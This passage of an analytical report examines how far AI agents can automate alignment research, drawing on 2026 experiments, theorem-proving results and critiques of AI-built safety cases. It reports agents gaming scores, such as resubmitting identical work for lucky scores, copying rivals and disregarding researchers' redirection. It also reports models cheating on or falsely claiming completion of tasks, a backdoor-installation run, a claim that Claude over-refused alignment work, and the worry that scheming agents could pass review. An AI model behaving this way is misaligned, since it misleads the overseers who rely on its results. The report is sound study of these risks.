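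Estimates of the overall effect tend to assume both more researchers and faster ones. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast, and offers a guess that its progress would be about 20 times faster. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews from March 2024 in which five AI researchers imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast. Neither scenario shows how much of the effect would come from speed alone, and both concern AI research in general, where computing power for experiments is a serious constraint.

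Faster thinking would help theory less if Soares is right that new frameworks often have to wait for people who didn't grow up with the old one. An AI that has learned a flawed framework could think within it 20 times as fast and still not see the flaw, and its copies would have the same trouble. Developers might need to train a new model with a different outlook, but they would first have to realize that the outlook was the problem.

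If speed does help, the best way for people to give AI a head start may be to do the work it can't speed up, such as starting an experiment that takes three years to run. This is the reverse of what the calendar argument suggests. Suppose an AI that can take over a theorist's project arrives in five years. If she starts now, she will have done five of its 25 years by then. That saves the AI only about nine months if the project is 90% thinking, but about two years and seven months if it is half thinking.

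### Why checking matters most

All of this assumes that people can use the AI's reasoning as soon as it appears. If a person has to approve each step before the next begins, checking adds to the project's length. Let $c$ be the time needed to check a piece of thinking, as a fraction of the time a person would need to do it. Then

$$T' = T\left[(1-f) + \frac{f}{k} + fc\right].$$

In the 90% case, if checking takes a tenth as long as thinking, the project takes 5.9 years, compared with 3.6 years without checking. If checking takes as long as thinking, the project takes about 26 years, slightly longer than if people had done it all themselves. A faster AI wouldn't help, since people would spend nearly all of that time checking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a growth model of automated AI research, has a similar result, in which growth slows if the share of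 tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, even if AI rapidly becomes more productive at the tasks it performs.

People could skip the checking if they had good reason to trust the AI. But as Carlsmith argues, evaluation can be a problem even when an AI isn't working against anyone. When work is hard to check, developers have trouble training AI to do it well, choosing the best of several attempts, and knowing when they can rely on the result. Serial or long work doesn't necessarily have these problems.

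So the argument for moving depends mainly on the work being hard to check. Formal mathematics is easy to check, however long the proof, and so is most dataset building. A chain of training runs is usually easy to check too, though people have a reason to start one early if nobody can shorten the runs.

Agent foundations is only partly hard to automate. AI may soon be able to prove its theorems, but no proof can show whether its definitions fit real AI systems. For the same reason, it is hard to automate deciding what counts as a good explanation in interpretability, judging what a test on a safe model implies about a dangerous one, or deciding how much a body of safety evidence shows.

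Work that is hard to check is harder for human researchers too. A theorist who spends three years on a definition may be no better than an AI at telling whether it is right, and her colleagues may never agree about it. She can expect to be needed for longer in such work, but that doesn't mean she will succeed at it.

Weighing safety evidence is about as hard to check as agent foundations, but many people can do it at once, which is an advantage for somebody thinking of moving. Adding a fifth theorist would not help with Soares's four slow pieces. When four people have already examined a safety case, though, another reviewer may notice an assumption they shared, particularly if she comes from a different field.

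## What AI systems have automated in alignment research so far

Two Anthropic experiments from 2026 provide much of the direct evidence about how much alignment research AI agents can do by themselves. Both used results that a computer could score, so the experiments can't show how well agents would do at work that people find hard to check. Anthropic ran and reported both experiments itself, though it has published the code.

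### The weak-to-strong experiment

In April, Wen and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The weak teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The student's main task was to pick the better of two chat responses. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a store of code. An agent could propose a method, train the student in under two hours, submit the student's answers and receive a score for performance gap recovered.

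Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and scored 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, these scores mean the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing power for training.

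The agents had advantages in this comparison. Two people working seven eight-hour days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code.

The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect practising on the test. Besides extracting answers from the score, agents trained the same method with many random seeds, which set the chance elements of a training run. In an extreme case, an agent kept the luckiest student, used it to teach the next one, and repeated this. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified entries that used shortcuts on mathematics and coding tasks, but some of the 0.97 score may still be due to luck.

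Better evidence comes from tasks the agents hadn't used to develop their methods. The researchers applied the two best methods from the chat task to judging mathematics and code, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the score of the human-tuned methods. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code, where the untrained guesses it relied on were much weaker.

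Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of question, and corrects its labels using the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers response A on a question where it is right 60% of the time, but the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

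$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.27,$$

so the student learns to lean towards B. If the strong model has no opinion and gives A a 50% chance, the result is 60%, and the teacher's label stands.

That second case is roughly what went wrong in production. The strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the method improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew because they only asked it for a single-letter answer. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but in the technical report it scored 0.78 on the original task, well below the top method. So the failed transfer shows that a high score on small models may not carry over, but it is weak evidence about the best method.

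### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. The agents' task was to find ways to train the behaviour out of small open models, with two to seven billion parameters.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They began with a literature survey that four other agents had compiled. In each round, an agent chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent that had chosen the method then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

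For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the training closed:

$$g = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of $g$ over three to five benchmarks. With three benchmarks, that is $(g_1 g_2 g_3)^{1/3}$. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third scores 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero, so an agent can't do well by fixing the behaviour in only one setting.

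| Alignment failure | Gap closed by the best agent method | Human ideas | Hours until agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
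| Privacy violation | 57% | none | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | none | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | none | – |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief) | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

The methods mostly held up in further tests. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure when tested with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents a conversation meant to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge rates the response. When the agents optimized just one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize, so the result seems to depend on people having built several different measures of each failure.

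The methods probably made models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly reduced a model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But the tests were small, so a score usually had to drop by more than about 11 to 13 points to count as a significant reduction. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them.

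Any one of these drops could be noise. But if the training had no real effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and ten independent scores would all fall only about once in a thousand times. These scores aren't independent, because they share test questions and several share a model, but chance is still a poor explanation for all ten drops.

Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and wrote in the abstract that the methods preserved general capability. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and changed the abstract's wording to "largely preserving".

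In another test, closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data, and the best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

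This result looks much better than April's attempt at production, perhaps because the agent worked directly on the large model instead of transferring a method from a small one. But Sonnet 5 chose its winner using the same Petri audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Anthropic calls the winning data roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to do far more than fix ten measured behaviours.

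### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people. Each person had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on one of the failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic's summary reports 85% for the agents and 20% for people on deception. The agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the human figure averages all six human ideas. When Anthropic compares only the best from each side, the agents' lead shrinks to 20%.

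The human researchers also couldn't see how their ideas performed and try again. A method scored zero if even one benchmark failed to improve or if it failed a capability test. Every human idea scored zero on three of the seven failures, which is why the agents needed no time to win on reward hacking. A good idea with one badly chosen setting would have scored the same zero as a useless idea. For this reason, Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might do better.

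Their other main caveat is that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points above the true value. Under the same assumptions, the best of six human ideas would score only about 6 points too high. The tests on unseen benchmarks show that the agents' methods work, but they don't correct the measured lead over people for this bias.

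The agents have a clearer advantage in cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding training hardware, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. Even if people with time to iterate could match the agents, paying them to search for training methods that score well on a fixed set of benchmarks would be hard to justify.

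### When human direction helped

The results of the two Anthropic experiments seem to conflict on whether agents benefit from human direction. In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents, only one of which received starting points. Each agent on that team was given a different and deliberately vague one, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of training examples. That team improved faster and reached a higher final score. Agents on the other team soon settled on a few approaches, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

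In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents a human-written idea in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully before improving it or trying something else. The two groups did about equally well.

These experiments tested different things. The April directions contained little expertise, but they gave the agents different starting points. Each August idea contained an expert's specific proposal, but all five agents in a team received the same one. Different starting points could easily help even if starting from an expert's idea doesn't.

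A smaller August test makes this explanation less secure. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven with one shared idea, and seven in which each of the five agents received a different idea. They measured variety by sorting the methods into eight families and calculating the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of recent methods in family $i$. The number of equally used families that would give the same entropy is $2^H$. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 families, and teams with a shared idea began at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8. Within about 20 methods the difference had disappeared, and later all the teams were down to about 1.3 families. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

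The benefit of spreading agents out didn't reappear. The newer model, the literature survey or the different problem might explain this. The April comparison also used only one team of each kind, so its result may have been partly due to luck.

The August results also don't show that agents can do without human ideas. Every team read a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they tried this only once. A researcher's new idea may add little because the agents have already read the existing ideas in the field.

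Human direction mattered more when agents had to decide what to measure. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to create benchmarks for AI research agents and revise each one over ten rounds. The benchmarks had to be difficult, and AI judges checked that the tasks were valid and possible.

Without human help, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so it was almost useless for distinguishing strong models. When the agent received a one-sentence instruction for a benchmark about whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, Opus 5's score fell to 83.1. When the agent received detailed instructions and a selected set of sources, the score fell to 65.9. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, Opus 5 scored 90.7 with the one-sentence instruction and 84.4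 with the detailed instructions and sources.

These numbers reflect more than the amount of human help. The unaided agent also chose its own subject, and the detailed instructions came with better source material. Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a benchmark about faulty training code. They copied an experiment halfway through, gave human advice to one copy and let the other continue alone, and the advice again helped.

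In one flawed draft, the agent left the answers in files that were supposed to contain neutral evidence, so the solvers scored almost perfectly on what should have been a hard task. A low or high score is therefore not enough to judge a benchmark. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as models improve. For now, their results are reasonably consistent with the August results. Expert direction added little once people had set the measure, and much more when the agent had to build one.

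### What the scores conceal

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a research organization, studied automated runs, each of which usually had four to six Claude agents working for about 16 hours. The agents competed on a leaderboard and produced a couple of hundred submissions per run, written in increasingly dense jargon. The team found the logs so hard to read that researchers often got the wrong impression.

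The researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would act differently without the competition. Another model rated how well the answers and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted. An agent could lie in these interviews, but the answers were often surprisingly frank.

In one run, agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, thought all the agents had stayed focused. But interviews showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had submitted more than ten nearly identical versions in the hope that a random error would favour it. The run still produced good work despite this gaming.

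In another run, agents tried to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that later training wouldn't remove. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then built harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. A repeat run went much the same way. The team considers this its most successful run by far, and suspects that the agents did better research because they could no longer improve their score.

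The third run had the most open-ended task. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude had influenced the opinions of AI safety researchers, and AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting it, hoping for a lucky score. Researchers told them to try new things, changed the scoring and supplied a better draft, but the agents went back to resubmitting.

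This is the same best-of-150 problem, but here the agents exploited it deliberately. Chen and colleagues caught agents doing the same in August. Of 1,601 methods, they flagged 39 for cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning an unchanged method to get a better score. None became a winning method. The August benchmarks were fairly precise, so luck could raise scores less than it could with Arcadia's erratic judges.

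Three runs are too few to say how often any of this happens. The blog post was also an odd test of research because the team had fixed the conclusion in advance, which they acknowledge may have encouraged the agents to cheat. But the backdoor run shows that agents can make progress without being given a score to maximize.

### Measures of AI research in general

METR's time horizons cover a much wider range of tasks. They measure tasks by how long a skilled person would need, not by how long an AI can work alone, and the AI usually finishes much faster. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

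Time horizons also vary between kinds of work. They are similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly well defined, and gradable by a computer, whereas people usually collaborate on projects that last months. AI companies train their models heavily on gradable tasks, so results on these tasks may overstate how useful the models are for other kinds of work.

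To turn a horizon into a gain in research speed, you also need to know how long people spend instructing the AI and checking its work. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at a task that takes a researcher eight hours. She spends half an hour giving instructions and one hour checking, and does the task herself when the agent fails. On average she needs

$$0.5 + 1 + 0.5 \times 8 = 5.5 \text{ hours},$$

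so she works about 45% faster. If checking takes four hours, she needs 8.5 hours on average and would have done better without the agent. Two alignment tasks with the same human completion time could therefore benefit very differently from the same AI.

The companies' own measures come closer to everyday research. Anthropic's index, which uses ratings made by Claude models, put the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads at 26% in August. Help Net Security, describing OpenAI's September announcement, reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Both figures are self-reported, and neither separates alignment from other AI research.

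In November, METR published an outside review of Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also reported METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. Anthropic redacted much of the review, and McCandlish acknowledged that this makes it harder for others to check.

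Anthropic expects the pace to rise further. In a filing for its planned stock market listing, it warned that it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI (UA.News, *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*). It had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, and it said it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight.

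### What came first

The clearest successes so far are in work that agents can divide among themselves and a computer can score. For example, *ReSI* (October 2026), a paper on automated safety training, describes a system that runs experiments to fix a model's known weaknesses and accepts each update only if it passes a fixed test combining several measures.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work into running experiments, making particular AI systems more aligned, and conceptual research. He groups benchmark design with conceptual research because he thinks it will be similarly hard to automate. By that division, Chen and colleagues automated much of the first two kinds of work for ten narrow failures, while people did what he counts as conceptual work. He expects agents to find training methods fairly soon that raise scores on alignment benchmarks,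 and they were already doing so on small models in August.

But the researchers chose problems that agents had a good chance of solving. Anthropic says it picked the weak-to-strong problem because that problem had a single objective measure. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks and matched each one to a model with plenty of room to improve. They also limited training to half an hour so agents could try many methods. Agents could make far fewer attempts at fixing a failure that only appears after days of work, and without a benchmark these agents would have nothing to optimize. We would expect most early successes to come from gradable work even if agents were equally good at everything else, because researchers can demonstrate success there most easily.

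The experiments provide even less evidence on whether being easy to divide made the work easier to automate. Neither study measured how progress changed as the number of agents grew. The August search was also partly serial, since five agents tried about 150 methods, roughly 30 each, and built on earlier results. Agents handled those chains well when each step took half an hour and ended in a score. Separating the effects of easy division and automatic scoring would require testing agents on long chains that a computer can score, and on work that many agents can share but no computer can score. Arcadia's blog post described a small attempt at the second test, in which agents spent most of their time resubmitting the same text.

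## Whether conceptual and theoretical work will be automated soon after

Theorists in agent foundations spend part of their time proving theorems. Proofs are easy to check, so AI's progress on them gives an early indication of how it will affect the rest of theoretical work. The results of 2026 should worry theorists who expected skill at proof to stay scarce for several years.

### Proving theorems

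FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that would each take a person about a week. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Africa gives 37.5% for the best model in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

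Epoch had corrected the test in the meantime, after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had errors, and all of those were scored as failures, then the best model of July 2025 solved about 9% of the sound problems and the best model of March 2026 solved about 65%. The corrections could therefore explain a good part of the rise since March 2026, but very little of the rise since July 2025.

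Unlike those problems, the ones in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* had no known answers when AI models tried them. Bloom runs a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and he picked 68 open conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. They had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

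With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five, including a question from 1931. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture, compared with about $10,000 in the original run. Astra made 172 full attempts on 56 of the other 63 conjectures without success. So AI could do some mathematics of this quality by itself, but still failed at most of it.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from a model it hasn't made public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 families and special cases for another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer put the average cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin found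 that the model had solved 16 problems he had worked on for years, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*.

People have checked only part of this work. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his specialty. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error in one had spread to the other two, and revised fourteen more. Leech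 and colleagues say such repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

Africa forecast that mathematics would lag machine learning by 6–12 months, which put the near-full automation of well-scoped mathematics between March 2027 and March 2028. But by October 2026 a model was already producing hundreds of research-level proofs, while people still had to intervene in more than half of the longer research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. Nobody has a common scale for the two fields, so we can't measure the lag precisely, but there is little sign that mathematics is behind, and it may well be ahead.

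One argument Africa reports for a lag could still hold despite the new results. In machine learning, running many experiments can partly replace intuition, but in theoretical computer science somebody has to decide which features of a real problem to leave out, and it is hard to check whether they chose well. Most of the new results start from a problem for which somebody had already made that decision.

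### Choosing what to prove

Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark does not cover finding problems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his research, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

Even a question that looks precise can have more than one meaning. Part of one Erdős problem asks about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, a term mathematicians can define in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how an earlier AI agent disproved the conjecture under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading remains open. Lean can confirm both of the agent's proofs, but it can't determine which reading Erdős cared about.

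Physicists have a more consequential dispute of this kind over Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a property called the mass gap. In October, OpenAI said its model had done the first part. A committee of five physicists then checked whether the Lean proof, which is about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Its members didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version of the proof.

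The mathematical physicist Peter Woit disagrees about what the model proved. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless someone also proves further properties of the theory. He says OpenAI's proof is of this kind. If he is right, the first part of the problem is still open even if the proof is correct.

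This difficulty is worse for alignment theorists because nobody has written an official problem statement for "what is an agent?" like the one Woit and the committee can consult.

Some evidence suggests that choosing questions was the scarce skill in mathematics too. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten long-standing problems. People then gave at least one of the problems to two other models in ordinary chats, and both solved it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier is often simply asking the right question.

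AI may already be learning to ask questions as well. After a model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture in May, OpenAI said that people choose which problems matter and what to pursue next, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*. But several mathematicians who looked at the October manuscripts suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae says OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked.

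If the model did pose them, it did so in fields where people have spent generations learning which questions are interesting. The Yang–Mills proof also had a good starting point, since it extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees no such starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off", though guesses like this have often been wrong in 2026. Agent foundations looks more like the mass gap, because its researchers think they still lack the basic concepts.

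Fast proofs could still help a theorist choose her definitions. If she proposed a definition of "agent", an AI could search overnight for absurd things that satisfy it, such as a falling rock. If it found one, she could discard the definition the next morning instead of a year later. If it found none, that wouldn't show that the definition fits the AI systems she worries about. But one theorist could test many more definitions this way, and someone who joined the field mainly to work out the consequences of definitions would have little left to do.

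### Research judgement outside mathematics

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked at work that needs judgement as well as execution. They gave research questions from unpublished machine learning papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results in both case studies. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

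This fits Africa's forecast that AI would learn execution before judgement. But two case studies can't show how large the gap is or how long it will last, and both companies have since released stronger models. The authors also knew how they had answered the questions themselves, which might have made them harsher judges.

There is much less evidence about philosophy and agent foundations, partly because it is hard to build a test without agreed answers. Alignment researchers' reports are mostly informal. Africa wrote in March that, in the AI Security Institute's experience, Claude too readily refused to help with alignment research. One prominent advocate of automating the field has conceded that getting models to do better work on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's weakest points, and that researchers haven't made much progress on it.

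Adamczewski and Bloom used an AI pipeline to translate 18 of the conjectures into Lean, and Bloom checked every translation. This is some evidence that AI can help with formalization, but mathematicians had already made those conjectures fairly precise. Formalization in alignment involves more, because the researcher first has to turn a worry about deceptive AI into a conjecture.

So the forecast that AI will soon do conceptual work rests mainly on how quickly it has learned other things. This is a serious reason, since many people in 2025 would have said research mathematics was safe from automation. But mathematics suits AI training unusually well, which makes progress there weaker evidence about conceptual work. A developer can have a model write thousands of attempts at a proof and use the proof checker Lean to reject the bad ones, but has to rely on people's judgment to evaluate a definition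 of "goal".

Some people expect training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks to improve judgement in general, and can point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise. People can usually tell good prose from bad, so their ratings are a reliable training signal. On tasks that are hard to supervise, the ratings are wrong in a consistent direction, and the model learns to reproduce the errors.

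### Errors that pass review

Bowkis and colleagues focus mostly on what happens once people give conceptual work to AI. They assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, and argue that people could still confidently deploy a dangerous system.

In the plan they criticize, each generation of agents helps people assess the safety of the next, so one overconfident assessment could let a misaligned agent join the team that builds all the later ones. Two parts of the assessment worry them most. The first is measurement, because researchers have to rely on proxies, such as an AI's honesty on a test or the behaviour of a weaker model deliberately trained to misbehave. People currently choose the proxies, and agents try to improve the scores. Once agents also choose the proxies, a flaw in a proxy will affect all the research that uses it.

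The second is combining evidence. Suppose people start out thinking it equally likely that the next agent is scheming or not. Agents then produce ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are $2^{10}$ to 1, and the risk is about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten papers assume the same theory of how AI systems form their personalities. If $q$ is the probability, given everything people have seen, that this theory is wrong and the papers therefore reveal nothing, the risk is

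$$P(\text{scheming}) = (1-q)\,\frac{1}{1+2^{10}} + \frac{q}{2}.$$

With $q = 0.2$, the risk is about 10%, a hundred times higher. The risk could be this high even if every paper were sound on its own terms, and ten more papers using the same theory would barely change it.

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes could be harder to find when AI does the research:

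- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones people don't notice.
- Agents make errors that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
- Agents with the same weights, training data and training methods tend to go wrong together.
- Agents can produce so much research that nobody can trace how all the evidence is connected.
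- Aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that no human can follow.

Some evidence supports the first two, though it mostly concerns mistakes that people did catch. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. In First Proof, a test of unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, AI systems confidently offered proofs for all ten problems in early 2026. The Sociable reports that only two of these survived expert review.

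Most sciences recover from mistakes like these. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. The mistake caused no disaster in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not have that long, because people could deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

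### Training AI for work that people judge badly

As one remedy, they consider training agents on a related task that people can check, and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design a good one. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent's predictions won't either. People also can't tell whether the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task, which is what they couldn't do in the first place. They would need either a theory of how training generalizes or a better way to evaluate the work.

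The other remedy is scalable oversight, which would break a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate between two AIs, a judge may only have to find one broken step in a chain of reasoning. A safety assessment doesn't reduce to such a chain, because some of its parts still call for judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a weak model is, and somebody has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods don't do this satisfactorily.

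They suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the first agent's score would depend on how accurate the predictions were. People would then have far less to read. But a good score would only show that the new studies capture the original conclusions, including any assumption the original studies shared.

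One critic thought the paper overemphasized the risk that people will be overconfident in AI research and underemphasized the risk that much of it will be wasted. The critic expected people to notice that some AI research is bad without knowing which parts, and so to trust all of it less. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only about as much as thousands of human ones would.

That seems right about careful readers, who in the example above would remember to include $q$. But they would still have to choose its value, and the risk is about 5% if $q$ is 0.1 and 25% if it is 0.5. A company that wants to release its next model has a reason to prefer the lower value.

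A specialist in testing physical machines such as robots thought the authors had overstated how much of the problem is hard. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter and measure how many they have tested. They also have methods for finding situations the list missed. This approach could turn part of a vague safety judgement into a number. The specialist agreed that it wouldn't show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment, or help much with combining correlated evidence.

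Another reader feared that researchers would improve their answers without anyone questioning the framework behind them. From the 1980s, some aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Outside researchers who studied how pilots and machines interact had to point out that meeting the specification was the wrong test of safety. More automated checking against the same specification wouldn't have revealed this.

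The advocate of automation who had conceded the weakness on fuzzy tasks was more hopeful in a separate exchange about correlated errors. He said that people will keep reviewing the important results for a while and can instruct the agents to avoid the errors they find. He also said that most of the small judgement calls in a project don't matter much, and that developers can collect examples from working alignment researchers to reach human-level research, so the AI doesn't have to generalize far beyond what people can do.

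His critic replied that the agents might develop good judgement that nobody can understand. An agent that reads and runs many papers' worth of research in a week will pick up a sense of what is worth trying, as an experienced scientist does over a career. Even if the agent is right, people would then have to follow its choices without knowing why, or overrule it and lose much of the benefit.

### Whether people judge better

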